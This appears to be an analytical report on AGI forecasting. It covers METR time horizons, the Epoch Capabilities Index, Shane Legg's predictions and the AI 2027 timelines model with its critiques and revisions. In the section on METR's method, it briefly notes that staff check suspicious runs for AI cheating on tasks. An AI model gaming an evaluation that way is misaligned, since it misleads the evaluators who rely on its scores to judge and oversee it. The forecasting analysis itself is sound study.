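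These results can't be converted into AGI Score points, because many educated adults would also struggle with scientific images. Clock reading is a more direct check, because a model must pass a clock-reading test, among others, to earn the 2 points for visual reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress*, models that beat people on doctoral-level science questions still failed to read analogue clocks, so they probably couldn't have earned those points when Stanford compiled the index.

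Spatial navigation memory had not reached human level by July 2026, when Epoch AI still described leading models as far below people on MindCube. This is consistent with a straight line through the MindCube scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5, which gives about 75% for that month.

A model's tendency to make up facts is partly separate from how much it knows. In April, GPT-5.5 set a record for accuracy on Artificial Analysis's factual test, but it made up answers more often than the best models did. Its 14-point gain over GPT-5.4 on that test came largely from greater knowledge. The firm's October index still scores the two abilities separately and gives accuracy twice as much weight as avoiding made-up answers.

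More knowledge makes the 4 points easier to earn. The AGI Score awards them to a model that gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions, and declining to answer doesn't count as a false answer. A model that can answer 60% of the questions correctly has to decline more than seven-eighths of the rest, while one that can answer 90% has to decline just over half of the rest. A company could therefore close this gap by adding knowledge, by training the model to decline questions it can't answer correctly, or both.

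One of the five barriers has been overcome, and there has been partial progress on most of the others. This roughly fits Khoja and Hiscott's sorting, since the ability they thought needed a breakthrough has improved the least.

### Judging a breakthrough in advance

The method depends on sorting the gaps correctly before anyone has closed them. Khoja and Hiscott could point to a trend or a rival's product for most of the engineering gaps, but for memory they had only the opinions of AI company leaders and the existence of some ideas. Plausible ideas in the field have often taken decades to work. If memory needs a paradigm shift after all, the forecast could be wrong by many years.

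Recent expert forecasts seem to have erred in the other direction. Todd found that even experts had expected too little progress, and that readers would have forecast well by assuming that what AI company leaders promised within six months would arrive in six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecast from March 2025, like Khoja and Hiscott's, examined the parts separately. Todd named four drivers of progress, such as pretraining and giving models more time to think, and argued that all four would keep working through 2028. So far they have, but the capability numbers Todd derived for the end of 2026 were too low. This is a reason to expect vision and accuracy sooner than forecast. It is much weaker evidence about memory, because Todd's numbers extended existing trends and memory storage has no trend to extend.

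### What a score of 95% leaves out

Khoja's 95% threshold makes the forecast easier to meet, because a model can reach it with half a domain missing. Memory storage is worth 10 points, so it has to be at least half solved. The other four gaps are worth 4 points or fewer each, so any one of them could stay open. If each of the five gaps has an independent 80% chance of closing and every smaller weakness disappears, the chance of reaching 95% is at least 66%, compared with 33% for closing all five.

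The missing points can matter a great deal. A model that lost only the 4 points for linking new things together would score 96%. It could remember a story and a phone number from last week, but it couldn't learn a new office procedure by name or reliably apply a client's corrections the next time. Another model could score 96% while giving false answers to a tenth of factual questions. An employer might find the second model tolerable for drafting but useless for legal research.

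This limits how useful the date is to a planner. Khoja gives even odds of a very high score by the end of 2028, but a model with that score might still be unable to learn a job the way a new employee does.

### Shane Legg's forecast

Shane Legg of DeepMind also expects a form of AGI within a few years, but defines it differently. In an interview with Hannah Fry, summarised by The Decoder, he described "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He gave it a 50% chance by 2028. He expected full AGI, which covers everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies, three to six years after minimal AGI.

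Legg kept to that figure in September 2026, after OpenAI released Astra, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), which relays a report in the *Financial Times*. He rejected Greg Brockman's and Jensen Huang's claims that AGI had arrived. He granted that the models can do some impressive tasks, but thought they fell short of OpenAI's own definition of AGI, the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work.

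Legg gives even odds by 2028 and Khoja gives 50% by the end of 2028, but they are forecasting different events. Legg's minimal AGI has to do what most people can do, while the AGI Score describes an adult who has mastered everything on the exam. Legg also describes an agent, which may be allowed to use the notes and search tools that the AGI Score's graders switch off. If a well-kept file of notes counts as memory, minimal AGI might not need the breakthrough on which Khoja's date depends.

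Legg is stricter in another respect, because passing every typical task isn't enough. Teams of people with full access to the system must then search for months without finding a weak point. A model with an AGI Score of 95% could fail on the first day if someone asked it to read a clock or recall what they had taught it the week before. Because the search takes months, an AI completed in December 2027 couldn't pass until 2028.

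## Forecasting on scales without a ceiling: time horizons and the AI 2027 model

Some forecasters avoid the ceiling of a percentage score by using a scale with no upper limit. The best known is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

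### From timing people to fitting a curve

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals who average about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They get the same instructions as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.

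The AI then attempts every task six times. Software marks the results, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

logit(p) = β × ln(H / t),

where t is the human time for a task, p is the AI's chance of completing it, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the 50% time horizon, because the logit is zero when t = H.

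GPT-5's 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon is only 25 minutes, according to figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong. These two horizons imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve gives a 99% horizon of roughly half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

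The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider than a constant chance of failure per minute would predict. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) raises the possibility that an agent's success rate falls exponentially with task length, as it would if the chance of failure were the same in every minute. The 80% horizon would then be about a third of the 50% horizon, or 44 minutes for GPT-5. The actual figure is lower, probably because length is only part of what makes a task hard. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

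METR plots time horizons on an axis where each step up is a doubling. On a linear axis, the points for all models from before 2025 would be at the bottom.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Doublings since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours | 1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 1.3 |
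| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About 40 hours | 1.7 |

Another reason to use doublings is that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). METR hasn't adopted an S-curve, because the growth shows no sign of slowing, and the early part of an S-curve gives almost no information about where it will level off.

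### Running out of long tasks

The time-horizon scale has no ceiling, but the available tasks limit how far up the scale models can be measured. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks, of which 31 took eight hours or longer, and warned that the latest models already failed at relatively few of them. It estimated that time horizons doubled every 196.5 days over the whole period and every 130.8 days for models since 2023.

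Opus 4.6 came out a week later. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the model's 12-hour time horizon. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at 130.8 days per doubling. In May, METR added a notice that it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

METR published a harder set of tasks on 20 November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the findings that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. But the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, because paying several experts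 to spend a month each on the same problem is expensive, and some of them would fail.

Errors in the human times affect the trend less than they affect the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, which is only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The check couldn't rule out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that would change the doubling time itself.

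### One trend, three finish lines

If horizons double every D months and the current horizon is H, the wait until a finish line F is

D × log₂(F / H).

The projections start from Astra's 40-hour horizon in early September 2026 and use a working month of 167 hours and a working year of 2,000. The 80% column is calculated by assuming that the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is as wide for Astra as it was for GPT-5.

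| Finish line | 50% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 80% success, doubling every 3.6 months | 50% success, doubling every 196.5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | September 2026 | May 2027 | September 2026 |
| One month | April 2027 | January 2028 | October 2027 |
| One year | May 2028 | February 2029 | September 2029 |

The dates range from a month already past to almost three years ahead, though all come from the same measurement of Astra. The choice of threshold task length affects the date most, but its effect is modest. A year is 50 times as long as a week, but getting from a week to a year takes only 5.6 doublings. If the fast trend holds, forecasters who disagree by a factor of ten about the threshold disagree by only a year about the date.

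That arithmetic assumes that each doubling is about as hard as the one before. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that, even within the tested range, going from 3 minutes to 30 is a smaller step in difficulty for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability is an interval scale. If that is right, steady doublings of the time horizon don't show that capability is growing exponentially.

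### Work that software can't mark

METR cautions that an eight-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do a day of anyone's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and its contractors know as little about the project as a new hire would. Horizons also differ between kinds of work, and METR expects them to vary by several factors of ten across all economically valuable tasks.

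The November update included some messier tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There has been some progress on the design task, where Faisal reports that Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" and that every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But there are too few tasks of this kind to fit a doubling time.

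Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their employees' use of AI. Naam calculates that the time horizon at 80% success is about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes for work inside Google. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. That gap is about five doublings, so even if AI improved as fast on internal work as on METR's tasks, it would be a year and a half behind. Naam finds that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that.

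The comparison has weak points. METR hadn't tested all the models, so Naam estimated the missing horizons from another index. Some of the tasks employees give AI may also be impossible as stated, which would lower the internal figure. But neither problem seems likely to explain a 33-fold difference, and OpenAI said in November that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones.

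### Epoch AI's index

The index Naam used, the Epoch Capabilities Index, applies a version of Rasch's model to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Each benchmark gets a difficulty and a steepness, each AI model gets a capability, and a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. If some models took both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so models can be compared even if they never took the same test. When models saturate one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one, so the index can keep rising. Its units are arbitrary, and no value stands for human level or AGI.

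GPT-6 Astra led in September with 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Astra and Fable 5.1, which nearly tied on the index, each averaged 65% of the marks. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two new models again roughly tied on the index, but on Epoch AI's tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. Neither model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee on any task. On research work, the models tended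 to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

One organisation's tasks are a small sample, and the gap might be different at a law firm. But a forecaster who used an index value as the threshold for AGI would have both models reaching it at the same time, even though an employer would notice a clear difference between them.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes superintelligent. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), produced with help from the forecasting firm FutureSearch, is the quantitative forecast behind the date. It forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder" instead of AGI. A company with such a system could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, each completing coding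 tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

Their more detailed method starts from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems such as speeding up a piece of machine learning code. Scores aren't limited to 100%, because code can nearly always run a little faster. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight, and the best AI in early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic counted the test as saturated at 1.5, roughly the best human's average score.

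To estimate the date of that point, they fitted a logistic curve to the record scores over time. A logistic curve needs a ceiling, and RE-Bench has no official one, so the forecast relied on a guess of about 2.0. The curve reached 1.5 in 2026. Changing the assumed ceiling by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. RE-Bench's designers estimated the highest achievable scores at 1.67 on average, and with that ceiling, a score of 1.5 is 90% of the way up the curve instead of 75%.

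A model that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, so AI 2027 lists what it would lack and estimates how long each gap would take to close. The table gives the median estimates, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complicated codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
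| Working without tests or other feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of the medians** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The model adds the times together because each milestone includes all the earlier ones, so the gaps close one after another. (Khoja and Hiscott's gaps could close in parallel, in which case only the slowest matters.) Adding medians gives too short a total when the estimates are as skewed toward long times as these. Lifland's range for the month-long tasks, for example, ran from 2 to 144 months.

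Starting from 2026, 42.5 months would end around 2030, but Lifland's median from the simulation was 2028. The difference came largely from an assumption that AI would speed up its own development. Lifland and Jurkovic later found a bug in the code for this speedup. If AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end, the multiplier halfway should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. They estimated that the bug shifted the median date by about nine months.

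*Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, a response on LessWrong, accepted the date for RE-Bench but expected the gaps to take much longer to close. *Comments on AI 2027* records the more general complaint that people are bad at guessing what a task requires, so new gaps appear once the old ones close. One reply there was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from real work. The complaint still has force because METR's November tasks exposed weak judgement in models that can do a week's programming.

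### The dispute over the curve

Lifland and Jurkovic also used a simpler method, extending METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025. They estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months and considered several shapes for the trend, including two that Lifland thought equally likely, one where every doubling takes the same time and one where each takes 10% less time than the last. The dates below use their median estimates and leave out AI speeding up research.

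| 80% horizon required | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Late 2028 | August 2027 |
| 10 years (Lifland) | Spring 2031 | Spring 2028 |
| Infinite | Never | December 2028 |

The accelerating curve reaches infinity because its doubling times, 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.6 and so on, add up to only 45 months however many there are. In the summer of 2025 a blogger called titotal published a long critique centred on this point, objecting that the curve predicts fast progress whatever the data. If AI in March 2025 had been able to do only one-second tasks, about a thousandth as long as the real ones, the accelerating curve would reach 1.5-month tasks only ten months later than in the table. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be almost four years. titotal also objected to the logistic curve for RE-Bench, but that curve had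 little influence on the result, because Lifland and Jurkovic set the range of saturation dates in the simulation by judgement.

Lifland promised several changes in response. The forecast already included one argument for acceleration, that an AI able to do a one-month project may need little more skill to do a two-month one, since people seem to find that step smaller than the step from one day to two. METR's doubling time had also shortened since 2024. These are decent reasons to expect some acceleration, but they don't support choosing 10% over 5% or 15%. In December 2025 the forecast gained a disclaimer that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", a reliance its authors considered unavoidable.

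No test result from early 2025 could have shown which shape of trend was right, yet the choice moves Lifland's date by three years, about as much as the choice of threshold does under a constant doubling time.

### What the later model changed

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, replaced both methods with a new model. It forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Progress in the model depends on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements. METR's time horizons are used to help estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires.

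By August 2026 the makers of the AI 2027 model no longer wanted to rely on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called the weaknesses of that approach "huge", citing the unknown finish line and the disagreement over acceleration. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on company revenue and one, which they prefer, based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. The uplift method extrapolates the doubling time of uplift minus one. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, for example, that quantity is 0.5, and three doublings raise it to 4, which makes them five times as fast.

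Uplift is closer to what the forecast is about, since it concerns engineers at real companies. But it is harder to measure, and a forecaster must still decide how much uplift amounts to an Automated Coder.

### How the forecasts have fared

GPT-5's horizon, extended by the trends of the time, gives a forecast for Astra. Other forecasts came with numbers of their own.

| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Result |
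|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*'s accelerating curve, end of 2025, 80% success | 4 hours | Probably under 1 hour |
| GPT-5 plus seven-month doublings, September 2026 | 8 hours | About 40 hours |
| GPT-5 plus 130.8-day doublings, September 2026 | 18 hours | About 40 hours |
| Cotra in January 2026, for the end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 40 hours by September |

The first result is an estimate based on Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon at 50% success, assuming a gap like GPT-5's. In August 2025, a reader of tdo's post had pointed to the mismatch as strong evidence against the accelerating curve. That same month, Greenblatt (2025) noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that horizons had not jumped to eight hours, which had seemed possible for that year. The doubling time had shortened, but only from 185 days in 2024 to about 135.

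A year later the same trend looked too slow. Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast for the end of 2026 was 40 hours, and Astra reached about that four months early. Part of the excess may come from METR's change of tasks, because horizons from the new set, which uses estimated human times, aren't strictly comparable with those from the old one.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that overall progress on the scenario's measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had forecast. At that pace, a development due in two years would take just over three. They later raised the figure to about 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70–90%.

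Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

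That is a large change to base on one estimate. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any factor from 1.3 to 3. Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. The forecast of a superhuman coder is still unresolved. The April 2025 medians were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland and 2033 for FutureSearch, after allowing for factors outside the models.

### Which value counts

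An open scale has no 100%, so forecasters have to choose a target value, and their choices so far have varied enormously. Lifland's 80% range for the time horizon a superhuman coder needs ran from one month to 1,200 years. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, reaching the top of that range would take more than five years longer than reaching the bottom.

A forecast date can also move because the forecaster changes the horizon required. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo had cut the horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive. At the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo was then using, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, with the rest of the shift coming from new data and a faster estimated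 trend. A forecaster can reasonably learn from using a new model that shorter horizons are more useful than expected, but a reader who saw only the new date might overestimate how much AI had sped up.

Some readers convert time horizons, which have no ceiling, back into a percentage. The newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* took an early estimate of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, set the threshold for a superhuman coder at 60 hours, and concluded that AI was 24% of the way there and would reach it in July 2026. The same model was 79% of the way if progress is counted in doublings from GPT-4's 4 minutes. The forecast was wrong even by the newsletter's own threshold, since Astra's horizon was still only about 40 hours in September. The threshold was also far below either forecaster's median for a superhuman coder.

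None of these thresholds marks AGI. An AI coder with a one-year horizon might still be unable to judge which research is worth doing, and METR's original tasks would not reveal this weakness. Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite horizon corresponds even to an Automated Coder. They took a better approach, defining the milestone by what a company would do and then asking which horizon corresponds to it. If a model reaches a one-year horizon and the company that made it still can't manage without its engineers, a forecaster who chose one year will know that the number was wrong.
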